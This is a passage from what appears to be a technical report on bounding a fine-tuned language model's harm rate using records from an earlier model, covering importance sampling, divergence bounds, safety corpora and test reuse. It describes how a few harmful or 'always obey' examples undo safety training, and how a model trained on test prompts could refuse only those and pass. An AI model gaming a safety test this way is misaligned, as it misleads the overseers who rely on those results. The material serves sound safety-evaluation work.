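The largest p that satisfies this is 0.018 for q = 0.0001 and 0.022 for q = 0.0003, roughly a tenth of what Pinsker's inequality gives. But this bound still allows p = 1 once KL reaches ln(1/q), which is 9.2 nats for q = 0.0001. In the example, a successor that always gave the harmful answer would have exactly that KL divergence from the earlier model.

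### Measuring uncovered mass without harm labels

To estimate U(C), the developer samples outputs from the successor, computes each one's ratio, and counts how many exceed C, which doesn't require judging whether any output is harmful.

Suppose that none of 10,000 successor outputs has a ratio above 2, and that the old corpus of 10,000 outputs is clean. The final bound now relies on two confidence limits, and allowing each a 2.5% chance of error keeps the total at 5%. Each limit is then 3.7 in 10,000, and the bound is

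p ≤ 2 × 0.00037 + 0.00037 ≈ 0.0011

If the developer had graded the same 10,000 successor outputs and found no harm, the bound would have been 0.0003. The unlabelled method needs as many new outputs and gives a weaker bound. It saves money only when grading costs much more than generating and scoring text, for example when experts have to check chemistry answers by hand.

In a mixed method, the developer relies on the old corpus for outputs with a ratio of at most C and has graders check only the new outputs with a higher ratio. In the three-answer example, about 100 of 10,000 successor outputs have a ratio above C = 2. Graders would read only those 100, a hundredth of the work of grading all 10,000, and would find them all harmful. If all 100 had been harmless, the bound would have been 0.0011.

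Neither method gives a useful bound when the models are far apart. At a KL of 10 nats, the log ratio averages 10 over the successor's outputs, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. If the limit C is well below 22,000, most outputs are likely to be uncovered. If C is 22,000 and q is known only to be below 0.0003, the upper bound on Cq is 6.6, which is uninformative because no harm rate can exceed 1.

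### Estimating harm by reweighting the records

Importance sampling uses the recorded labels to estimate p directly, with no worst case. The developer multiplies each label by the density ratio of its output and takes the average:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ hᵢ

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible corpora is p. Any single corpus can be far off, however. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, write the variance in a form that becomes, for harm labels,

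Var(p̂) = (1/n) (average of w × h over the successor's outputs − p²)

In the three-answer example that average is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so with 10,000 records the standard deviation is 0.01, as large as p. Each harmful record adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, and the corpus contains one on average. The corpus has a 37% chance of containing none, which makes the estimate 0. The estimate has a 37% chance of being 0.01 and a 26% chance of being 0.02 or more.

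When every label hᵢ is 0, the sum is 0 whatever the weights, so a clean corpus gives an estimate of zero for every possible successor, including one that always produces harm. The empirical variance is also zero, so the usual standard error does not reveal the problem. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a zero estimate as (1 − q)ⁿ and concludes that n must be much larger than 1/q.

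They also show that reweighting can do worse than fresh sampling when the event is much rarer in the records than under the distribution of interest. Their proof uses a sample size of 1/√(pq), which is 1,000 in the example. A thousand fresh answers from the successor would contain about ten harmful ones, while a thousand records would contain 0.1 on average. Angell and colleagues do the opposite, sampling from a deliberately unsafe model to make harm common.

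Longer texts add to the variance. Jiang and Li (2016) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that it easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, the squared ratio for a whole 200-token text averages about 17,000.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

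p̂ = Σ wᵢ hᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and usually reduces its variance, but adds some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded label. The estimate starts as one of the earlier policy's performance and moves towards the new policy's as the data grow (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017, *Bootstrapping with Models*). With too few records, a developer would therefore tend to get an estimate close to the earlier model's low harm rate. If the dataset contains no harmful records, the estimate is still zero.

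The doubly robust estimator adds a harm predictor, which gives each output a predicted probability of harm ĥ. The developer averages the predictions over the successor's own outputs, then uses the records to correct the predictor's errors:

p̂ = (average of ĥ over the successor's outputs) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)

Suppose that in the three-answer example the predictor gives the harmful answer a 0.9 probability of harm and the safe answers 0. The first term is 0.009, and each harmful record adds 100 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.001. The standard deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and a clean corpus gives an estimate of 0.009 instead of zero. All of that improvement comes from what the predictor learned about the harmful answer from other data. A predictor trained only on a clean corpus would most likely predict no harm anywhere, and the estimate would be zero again.

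No estimator can recover information that the records lack. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove this by comparing two worlds that differ only in the rewards for some set B of actions. If the data contain no action from B, any estimator gives the same answer in both worlds and must be wrong in at least one. For harm labels, their lower bound on the worst-case root-mean-square error is

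½ × (successor's probability of B) × √(probability that the records miss B)

If B is the harmful answer and there are 10,000 records, this is ½ × 0.01 × √0.37 ≈ 0.003, about a third of p. A doubly robust estimate can improve on this figure only because its predictor adds outside information about B.

### Confidence bounds from weighted records

To get a bound, the developer has to add a margin for chance to the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives this margin for any average of independent values in a known range. Jiang and Li state the margin as b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where b is the width of the range, δ is the accepted probability of error, and n is the number of values. In the three-answer example, the weighted harm labels range from 0 to 100. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.36, which is useless because a harm rate can't exceed 1.

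The developer can do much better by weighting the harmless outputs. Give each record the value wᵢ if the output is harmless and its ratio is at most 2, and 0 otherwise. On average, this value equals the share of the successor's outputs that are harmless and have a ratio of at most 2, so it can't exceed 1 − p. The values lie between 0 and 2, and the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.024. A clean corpus in the example would have an average value of about 0.990, so

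1 − p ≥ 0.990 − 0.024, and therefore p ≤ 0.034

The bound works even when no harmful output has been recorded. The ratios should average 1 over the earlier model's outputs. Here the average is 0.010 too low because the successor places that much probability on outputs absent from the corpus, and the bound counts that probability as harm. Self-normalising would hide the shortfall by rescaling the ratios to average 1.

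The margin still shrinks slowly as the number of records grows. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 6 million records, whereas 3,000 answers from the successor, none of them harmful, would bound p at 0.001 directly.

Research on confidence bounds of this kind usually aims to guarantee a minimum reward, which corresponds to a maximum harm rate if harmless outputs earn the reward. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bounds a new policy's performance using records from other policies, without running the new policy. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as a concentration inequality designed for importance-weighted rewards, and report that such methods can need impractically large amounts of data.

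A bound by Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, doesn't require a largest ratio, only a finite chi-square divergence. Applied to harm labels, it becomes

p ≤ p̂ + √((1 − δ)(1 + χ²) / (δn))

For a clean corpus of 10,000 outputs in the example, this gives 0.063 at 95% confidence. The simpler route, which bounds q at 0.0003 and then applies the chi-square bound, gives 0.018 from the same data because it accounts for the rarity of harm in the records. The first method's margin also grows quickly with the confidence level, reaching 0.46 at 99.9%.

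Metelli and colleagues also discuss the effective sample size, n/(1 + χ²), a common measure of how many fresh samples would be as informative as the records. It describes how well the records estimate typical quantities, but it can badly overstate how well they estimate a rare one. In the example, the effective sample size is about 4,800, almost half the size of the corpus. That many fresh answers would contain about 48 harmful ones, while the corpus contains one on average.

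In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2021), Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues prove a bound for the self-normalised estimator. They simulate new draws from the earlier policy to measure how much the weights vary, which needs no new labels. Their theorem assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward, as when a classifier must pick the single correct category. Harmlessness doesn't fit this assumption, because most prompts have many harmless answers. The bound also includes an allowance for the random choice of situations. For 10,000 records at 95% confidence, this allowance is 0.014 even if the two policies are identical.

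Bootstrapping needs less data. The analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records and sees how much the estimate varies. Hanna and colleagues report that earlier work with this method improved data efficiency tenfold, but they point out that it has no guarantee for finite samples. This weakness is severe when harm is rare, because if the records contain no harmful cases, neither will any resample, and bootstrapping the weighted harm labels will give an upper limit of zero.

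All of these weighted methods need the earlier model's probabilities. A developer who kept the model can compute them, but an outside auditor with only the recorded text would have to estimate the weights. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate how errors in the weights affect intervals that should contain one future outcome with a stated probability. The guaranteed probability falls by half the average absolute error in the weights, so an average error of 0.1 lowers a 95% guarantee to 90%. Because these intervals cover single outcomes, the result does not directly bound an average harm rate.

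*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) avoids density ratios. It takes the highest and lowest performance among all the value functions in a chosen class that are consistent with the data. This again assumes realizability, meaning that the true value function belongs to that class. For a safety corpus, the class would have to contain a harm predictor that is correct even for kinds of output the corpus lacks.

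### How many records does a given distance require?

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs roughly

n ≈ exp(KL)

records when the log ratios of the successor's outputs cluster around their average. Well above this number the estimate is accurate, and well below it the method fails for some quantities. At 5 nats, exp(KL) is about 150 records, at 10 nats about 22,000, and at 20 nats about 485 million.

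At a divergence of 10 nats, the earlier model writes a typical successor output about exp(10) times less often than the successor does. A corpus with far fewer records than that misses most of what the successor typically writes. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this failure using the constant 1, whose weighted average should be 1 but stays clearly below it. The same shortfall makes the bound from harmless outputs rise towards 1, while the ordinary estimate from a clean corpus stays at zero.

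The rule can be off by a large factor. Suppose an answer involves 100 independent choices between two wordings, and the earlier model picks the first wording half the time while the successor picks it 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 records. But the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the number needed could be about 50 times higher or lower. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead relates the required sample size to the chi-square divergence, and here 1 + χ² is 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis think sample sizes based on variance are often much larger than good performance requires. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) finds that the number needed depends on which quantities the analyst wants to estimate.

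For rare harm, exp(KL) can be far too small. The KL of 0.074 nats in the three-answer example would suggest that a single record is enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which compares the earlier model's outputs with only the harmful outputs of the successor. The proofs by Beh and colleagues imply that this divergence splits into two parts, which gives

n ≈ (1/q) × exp(KL between the two models' harmful outputs)

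In the example there is only one harmful answer, so the second factor is 1 and the developer needs about 10,000 records. If the two models' harmful outputs differed by 5 nats, the developer would need about 1.5 million. Because of the factor 1/q, the developer needs more records from the earlier model if that model was safer.

A small variance among the weighted records doesn't show that the sample is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis used the example with 100 choices to estimate a quantity whose true value they knew, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total weight, and treating a share above about 0.01 as a warning.

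They also give a case in which this check fails. Suppose the earlier model chooses evenly among a million outputs, while the successor gives one of them half the time and chooses evenly among the rest otherwise. A corpus of 10,000 records from the earlier model has a 99% chance of missing that one output. If it does, every recorded ratio is about 0.5, so no weight stands out. A developer who knows the exact probabilities can still tell from the average ratio of 0.5 that half of the successor's probability is missing.

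### Using the same test data more than once

Developers usually compare many versions of a model, keep the best one, and may use test results to decide what to train next. Whether a bound still holds after this depends on which part of it was calculated from the data.

In the ratio, chi-square and KL bounds, the developer uses the data only to limit q. The rest of each bound is an inequality that holds for every successor. So if the developer can calculate the divergence exactly, one 95% limit on q gives valid bounds for any number of successors at once, even for one trained on the corpus itself. The earlier model must still have been fixed before the developer drew the corpus.

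Importance sampling has no such protection. Jiang and Li note that the new policy must not depend on the records the estimator uses. A developer could train a successor to avoid the exact wording of every recorded harmful output. The importance weights on those records would then be close to zero, making the estimated harm rate close to zero too, even though the successor might produce the same harm in other words.

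With a prompt set, each candidate model writes its own answers, and choosing a model by its test result causes a different problem. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true harm rate of 5 in 10,000. Each has a 0.7% chance of giving 10,000 harmless answers. If their results are independent, about seven candidates will do so, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. A developer who picks one of these candidates and claims its harm rate is below 3 in 10,000 will be wrong.

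If the developer fixed the 1,000 candidates before testing, dividing the 5% error probability among them solves this. Each candidate gets an error probability of 0.00005, and the bound for a clean test of 10,000 answers becomes

ln(1,000/0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 0.001

instead of 0.0003. The bound rises only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million of them would raise it to 0.0017. Kuzborskij and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate with the best confidence bound instead of the best estimate, which makes the choice itself more cautious. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build a guarantee into the learning algorithm. The user sets a minimum performance, and the algorithm limits the probability of returning any policy below it.

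Dividing the error probability becomes harder when results influence later training. If the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed, each round doubles the number of possible outcomes, so 20 rounds can lead to about a million different final models. The correction has to cover all of them. A clean final test on the same 10,000 prompts then bounds the harm rate at 0.0017 after 20 rounds and 0.0072 after 100.

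A test can't bound a model's harm rate on other prompts if the model was trained on the test prompts. With a 10,000-prompt test, for example, the model could learn to refuse those prompts and answer every other harmful request, and the test would find no harm. Generating new answers doesn't help, because those prompts can no longer be treated as a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use.

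*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse one test set many times when each question may depend on earlier answers. The developer works freely with one set of prompts and can query a second, hidden set only through an algorithm. For each model, the algorithm compares the harm rates on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the rate from the visible set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden rate with random noise added.

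With this method, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but only while large disagreements are rare. Each large disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and once that is gone the developer needs new prompts. The method also fails if anyone trains on the hidden prompts or reads the individual results. For rare harm, the main obstacle is accuracy, because the error with n hidden prompts is at best on the order of 1/√n. With 10,000 hidden prompts, that is about 0.01, more than 30 times the bound from a single clean test on unused prompts.

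## Do recorded safety corpora cover a fine-tuned model's outputs?

The bounds in the previous section require the earlier model's harm rate q, and most also require some measure of how the two models' probabilities compare. Prompts, answers and harm labels don't supply either on their own. The labels can be used to estimate q only if the answers are a random sample of the earlier model's outputs, and the text of an answer doesn't show how probable it was under either model.

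### What a corpus has to record

To get a bound from a corpus, a developer needs a record of:

- the exact version of the model that wrote each output, with its full context, including any hidden instructions
- the probability of each token under the settings in force, or the model weights needed to recompute it
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens
- the method of choosing prompts, and the rule for keeping or discarding items
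- the grader and its instructions

Token probabilities are easy to record wrongly. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which leaves the rarer token at about 0.01%. If the developer collects the corpus at 0.5 and releases the same model at 1, that one token has a density ratio of 98 without any fine-tuning. The probability at 0.5 can't be calculated from a log that holds only the chosen token's probability at temperature 1, because the rescaling depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens.

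Some decoding settings make the ratio infinite. With greedy decoding, for example, the earlier model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has one possible output and every other text has probability zero. Suppose the successor samples its tokens and matches the earlier model's greedy choice 99% of the time at each step. It will then reproduce a 200-token recorded text in about 13% of cases. The other 87% of its outputs are uncovered at any limit C, so the uncovered-mass bound on the harm rate can't fall below 0.87.

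Truncated sampling causes a milder version of the problem. A common form, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. If the successor picks a token outside the earlier model's set once in 1,000 tokens, about 18% of its 200-token answers have an infinite ratio. The developer could get finite ratios by recomputing the earlier model's probabilities without the cut-off, but those probabilities would come from a distribution that didn't produce the data.

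The rule for keeping items can distort q by any factor. If a curator keeps harmful outputs with probability k₁ and harmless ones with probability k₀, the harmful share of the corpus is

k₁q / (k₁q + k₀(1 − q))

A corpus that is half harmful could come from a model that is harmful half the time and a curator who keeps everything. It could also come from a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a curator who is 9,999 times as likely to keep a harmful output as a harmless one. We can't tell which from the labels unless we know the ratio k₁/k₀.

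Selecting prompts because an earlier model failed on them has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering each prompt harmfully, and a curator runs each prompt once and keeps only the failures. The recorded harm rate is 100%. If the same model answers those prompts again, its expected harm rate is 1%, so it appears a hundred times safer even though it hasn't changed.

### What recent agent corpora contain

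Several recent safety corpora contain records of agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Each record, called a trajectory, includes the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs.

ATBench is a set of 500 such trajectories, which *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses to test models that detect unsafe behaviour. Its authors generated the trajectories in stages:

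1. Sample a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, and decide whether the trajectory will end safely.
2. Have a planner write out the task, the tools, the steps and the exact point at which the risk appears.
3. Have separate generators write the user's request, the tool results and the agent's replies. At the risky step, the agent's reply follows the outcome decided in stage 1.

Half of the trajectories are unsafe because the designers wanted an even split, so the records don't show how often any model fails without being told to. Even if they included a probability for every token, the denominator of the density ratio would be the probability under a generator following a script.

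The labelling was careful. Four models from different families judged each of the 500 trajectories, and two human experts independently reviewed the 227 on which the models disagreed. To train its own detector, the laboratory synthesised over 100,000 trajectories in the same way and kept about 52% of them after filtering. An unsafe trajectory passed the filter only if the failure was visible in the text, so the filter selected items by outcome.

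PolicyTraj-20K was built differently but has the same limitation. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an unnamed language model write more than 20,000 complete trajectories, including the user's words and the tools' output. They varied the tasks and environments to get both safe and unsafe cases, then removed inconsistent items and near-duplicates. Each item contains a trajectory, the applicable safety rule, an explanation and a label. Because the model also wrote the user and tool parts, the factors for those parts don't cancel from the density ratio as they would if real users and tools had supplied them.

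OpenAgentSafety comes closer to supporting a bound, because its agents work with real browsers, file systems and command lines. But its tasks are designed to expose risks, and 189 of the 289 trajectories that Jiang and colleagues use from it are unsafe. The unsafe share in their six test sets ranges from 50% in ATBench, which by then had 1,000 trajectories, to 100% in AgentHazard. Their R-Judge set has 1,242 records, although the original release had 569, and they warn that their splits can differ from the source releases. To estimate a harm rate from these records, a developer would first have to find out where each one came from.

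These properties are acceptable in corpora meant for detectors, which need many examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. A random sample of ordinary agent behaviour would contain very few unsafe examples.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Even a developer who keeps proper records needs the fine-tuned model to be close to the earlier model, and how close it is depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely.

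*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared four methods of training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. Two methods trained on the model's own answers, and two on answers from other sources. At equal accuracy, the first two changed the model much less, as measured by KL divergence. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

Their theory explains why. Suppose the earlier model solves a problem 20% of the time. The closest policy that always solves it never gives a wrong answer and makes each correct answer five times as likely. Its KL divergence from the earlier model is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, and no density ratio exceeds 5. If 1 in 10,000 of the earlier model's answers to that problem were harmful, at most 5 in 10,000 of the new policy's could be. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of RL ends at this closest policy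 under certain conditions, but note that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

Most measured distances are larger. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). In the table, SFT uses answers from a larger model, Self-SFT uses correct answers the model itself wrote before training, and GRPO is a widely used RL method.

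| KL divergence after training | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 61.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 48.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 1,254.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 846.6 | 34.9 |

In every row, GRPO moved the model at most one-seventh as far as either supervised method did. The Self-SFT column also shows that training a model only on its own earlier answers doesn't keep it close to where it started.

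To turn these values into bounds, one has to assume that they are in nats and cover whole answers, which Chen, Razin and colleagues don't state. They also average the log ratio over the earlier model's outputs, whereas the KL bound in the previous section averages it over the successor's. The argument from sorting outputs into harmful and harmless works in this direction too, and gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

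When q is close to zero, this is roughly p ≤ 1 − exp(−KL). Suppose the earlier model had produced 10,000 harmless outputs on the same prompts, so that q is below 0.0003. The smallest divergence in the table, 0.4, then limits the successor's harm rate to 0.33. The limit is 0.78 for a divergence of 1.5, 0.93 for 2.6, and at least 0.95 for every other value in the table.

So for the model with the smallest divergence, a bound of 3 in 10,000 from a test that found no harmful outputs becomes a limit of less than a third on the successor's harm rate. If the 0.4 had been an average over the successor's outputs, the limit would have been 0.085. These figures aren't proper confidence bounds, because each divergence was estimated from 100 examples with no allowance for error.

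The choice of prompts is a more serious problem. Both studies measured divergence on the task they trained for, such as exam questions, so their measurements can bound harm only on those questions. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer, reports high divergence from the base model on safety prompts and very low divergence on general ones. A developer who measured only the general prompts would have missed most of the change.

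KL is also a poor guide to which behaviours have changed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicts how much accuracy a model loses on older tasks, and a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in their language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52. When they trained the Llama model on MMLU, for example, Self-SFT produced a smaller divergence than SFT but a larger accuracy loss (34.6 percentage points versus 28.9).

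### Where in the answer the change falls

A divergence of a few nats can come from one large change or many small ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training and found that most of the divergence falls on the first few tokens of the answer. The training mainly teaches the model to open with a refusal such as "I cannot".

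*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how training works. Once an answer begins as a refusal, even the base model tends to continue refusing. Because the later tokens are already likely, training changes little there, and nearly all of the learning happens in the opening.

However, the pattern depends on the training method. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports this pattern in models trained with two preference-based methods, DPO and NPO. Supervised training on augmented data moved the model further from its base and spread the change more evenly over later tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and training causes the most divergence around the decision token. *SAVeR²* reports high divergence throughout the answer on safety prompts.

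A recorded corpus covers a successor model better when fine-tuning changes only the opening of its answers than when it slightly shifts the probability of every token. Suppose the earlier model starts to comply with a certain type of request 1 time in 1,000 and the successor 1 time in 10, and that both continue in the same way after the same opening. Every compliant answer then has a density ratio of 100, regardless of length. If half of the compliant answers are harmful, a corpus of 10,000 outputs contains about five harmful ones, and importance sampling estimates the successor's harm rate at 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.022. This estimate is imprecise but informative. Small shifts in the same direction at every token would instead multiply into a very large ratio over a long answer.

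These studies compare a model with a less safe base, while the developer here starts with a safety-trained model and changes it further. The developer can draw the same curve for their own two models, but should average over text that the successor wrote, because only then do the divergences at each position add up to the KL divergence in the previous section's bound. Curves averaged over a fixed set of answers, which are common in this research, show where a change occurs but not its total size.

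### Good coverage despite a large KL divergence

Because KL is an average, a small share of extreme outputs can dominate it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that avoids this, the coverage profile. For a distribution π and a model π̂ that should cover it,

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability, for an output y drawn from π, that π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N

If π is the successor and π̂ is the earlier model, this is the uncovered mass from the previous section, except for outputs whose ratio is exactly N. A small value means good coverage.

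Suppose that 99.9% of the successor's outputs have a ratio below 2 and the earlier model could never have written the other 0.1%. The KL divergence is then infinite, so a bound based on it is vacuous. But the uncovered mass at C = 2 is only 0.001, so if q is below 0.0003, the successor's harm rate is at most 2 × 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0016.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also show a gap between the two measures in trained models. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task with problems of different lengths and compared each model with the distribution of its training data. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. They do prove a link between the two measures,

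Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1) for N above e ≈ 2.72

but it can be very loose. At 10 nats and N = 100 it gives 2.8, which is no limit at all on a probability. A developer who has both models should therefore measure the uncovered mass directly instead of inferring it from KL.

Their theory can't replace that measurement. It explains why a model trained to predict text gives reasonable probability to most of the text in its training distribution. This suggests that a successor trained on the earlier model's outputs will still be able to write what the earlier model wrote, but a harm bound requires the reverse, that the earlier model could have written what the successor writes.

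Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves exactly like the earlier model 99% of the time and gives a new kind of harmful answer the other 1%. Every output of the earlier model is still almost as likely as before, so the fine-tuned model covers the earlier model's outputs nearly perfectly, and the KL divergence averaged over those outputs is only 0.01 nats. However, the corpus recorded from the earlier model contains none of the new harmful answers.

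Chen, Huang and colleagues also use the measure for a different purpose, which is to tell whether the best of N attempts at a task will succeed. Missing a small share of outputs hardly matters for that. One of their examples has a data distribution with two outcomes, one of them rare. A moderately sized training set may well contain only the common outcome, and the fitted model then gives the rare one zero probability. This makes the KL divergence infinite. Coverage is still good because the missing share is tiny, but that share would be the entire harm rate if the rare outcome were a harmful answer.

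### Estimating from logged human feedback

In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether people's rankings of one language model's responses can show how well another model would do. The first model gives K responses in order, and a person reorders them. A model's score is the probability that the response it puts first is the one the person prefers.

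They compare a reward model fitted to the rankings, importance weighting, and the doubly robust combination of the two. They also introduce a version that weights the set of responses instead of the ordered list. If people rank all seven of seven possible responses, there are 5,040 orders but only one set. Both models produce that set with certainty, so the weight is 1 and the variance from weighting disappears. Weighting the set is valid only if a person's preference depends on which responses they see and not on the order they see them in.

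Bhargava and colleagues compared estimators in a simulation with seven possible responses per query and, by default, 3,000 logged rankings. The doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest absolute error, averaged over 50 runs, and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. Plain importance weighting did worst when people ranked all seven responses. The fitted reward model had the correct mathematical form in these tests, which favours the estimators that use it.

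The results don't carry over well to rare harm. A ranking shows only which response someone preferred, and both responses may be harmful. Because the number of possible texts is enormous, the method also keeps only the L most frequent responses to each query and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries would almost never be among them, so the calculation would give it a probability of zero.

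Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, consider the case where nobody recorded the logging model's probabilities, which all the weighted estimators need. Their method, DataCOPE, trains several reward predictors on the same records and applies them to the new policy's actions. Disagreement between the predictors suggests that the records contain too few similar cases. DataCOPE also measures randomness in the outcomes, which more records wouldn't reduce. It can also use held-out records to learn how disagreement and randomness relate to the size of the error.

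Sun and colleagues developed this for medical decisions, where each action has a visible range of outcomes. But predictors trained on a clean safety corpus would probably all predict no harm, even for kinds of answer the corpus lacks, and their agreement would look like good coverage. Testing them on the held-out records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those records also come from the earlier model.

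### Comparing kinds of answer instead of exact texts

Weighting sets instead of ordered lists is a special case of comparing groups of outputs, an idea raised earlier for texts that mean the same thing. A developer might sort outputs into refusals, harmless help and compliance with a harmful request. If π₁(g) is the share of the successor's outputs in group g, and h₁(g) is the share of that group that is harmful, the harm rate is

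p = Σ π₁(g) h₁(g)

The developer can measure π₁(g), the share of new outputs in group g, by sorting them, which is easier than judging harm. Under the proposal, the developer would then take the harmful share of each group, h₀(g), from the old labels. This assumes that the harmful share of each group is the same among the new outputs, so that h₁(g) = h₀(g).

Suppose refusals are harmless, and the earlier model complied in 1% of its outputs, 10% of which were harmful, so q is 0.001. The successor complies in 5% of its outputs. If the assumption holds, 10% of those are harmful too, and p is 0.005. But if the successor gives more detailed answers and 60% of them are harmful, p is 0.03, six times the estimate. The two cases can't be told apart from the old labels, because the group sizes and old records are the same in both.

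The evidence on token positions suggests that the assumption is reasonable if fine-tuning changed only the opening tokens and the developer groups answers by their exact opening. The two models then continue alike within each group, so the same share of their answers is harmful. If the change continues through the answer, as *SAVeR²* reports for safety prompts, there is no reason to expect the shares to match. The developer can check this by measuring how much the two models' token probabilities diverge after the opening on the successor's own compliant answers.

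Without the assumption, the group sizes still give a bound. If refusals and ordinary help are always harmless, the successor's harm rate is at most 5%, the share of outputs in which it complies. To tighten the bound, the developer can have graders check only those outputs, about 500 in a sample of 10,000. This resembles the mixed method in the previous section, but it doesn't use the old corpus.

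## Does a low harm rate survive fine-tuning?

A developer who can't compare the two models' probabilities can't rule out a large rise in harm after fine-tuning, but such rises might be rare in practice. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving the same harmful requests to models before and after fine-tuning. The harm rate in these experiments is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so it is much higher than the rate in everyday use would be.

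### Large increases from small datasets

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each version on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

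| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The obedience examples taught the model to describe itself as an assistant that always obeys. They contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, and each model was trained for only one pass over each dataset. The harm rates before fine-tuning vary because the models received different system prompts with each dataset.

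The Alpaca and Dolly results matter most to a well-meaning developer, who wouldn't train on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a harmless dataset of questions about images. Before this fine-tuning, none of the model's answers to the 330 instructions got the top harm score. If those instructions were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the model's harm rate would be 0.9%. After fine-tuning, the rate was 18.8%, about 20 times that bound.

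Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. In every harmless-data run the researchers broke down by category, the harm rate rose more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds, so a test that left these out would have understated the change.

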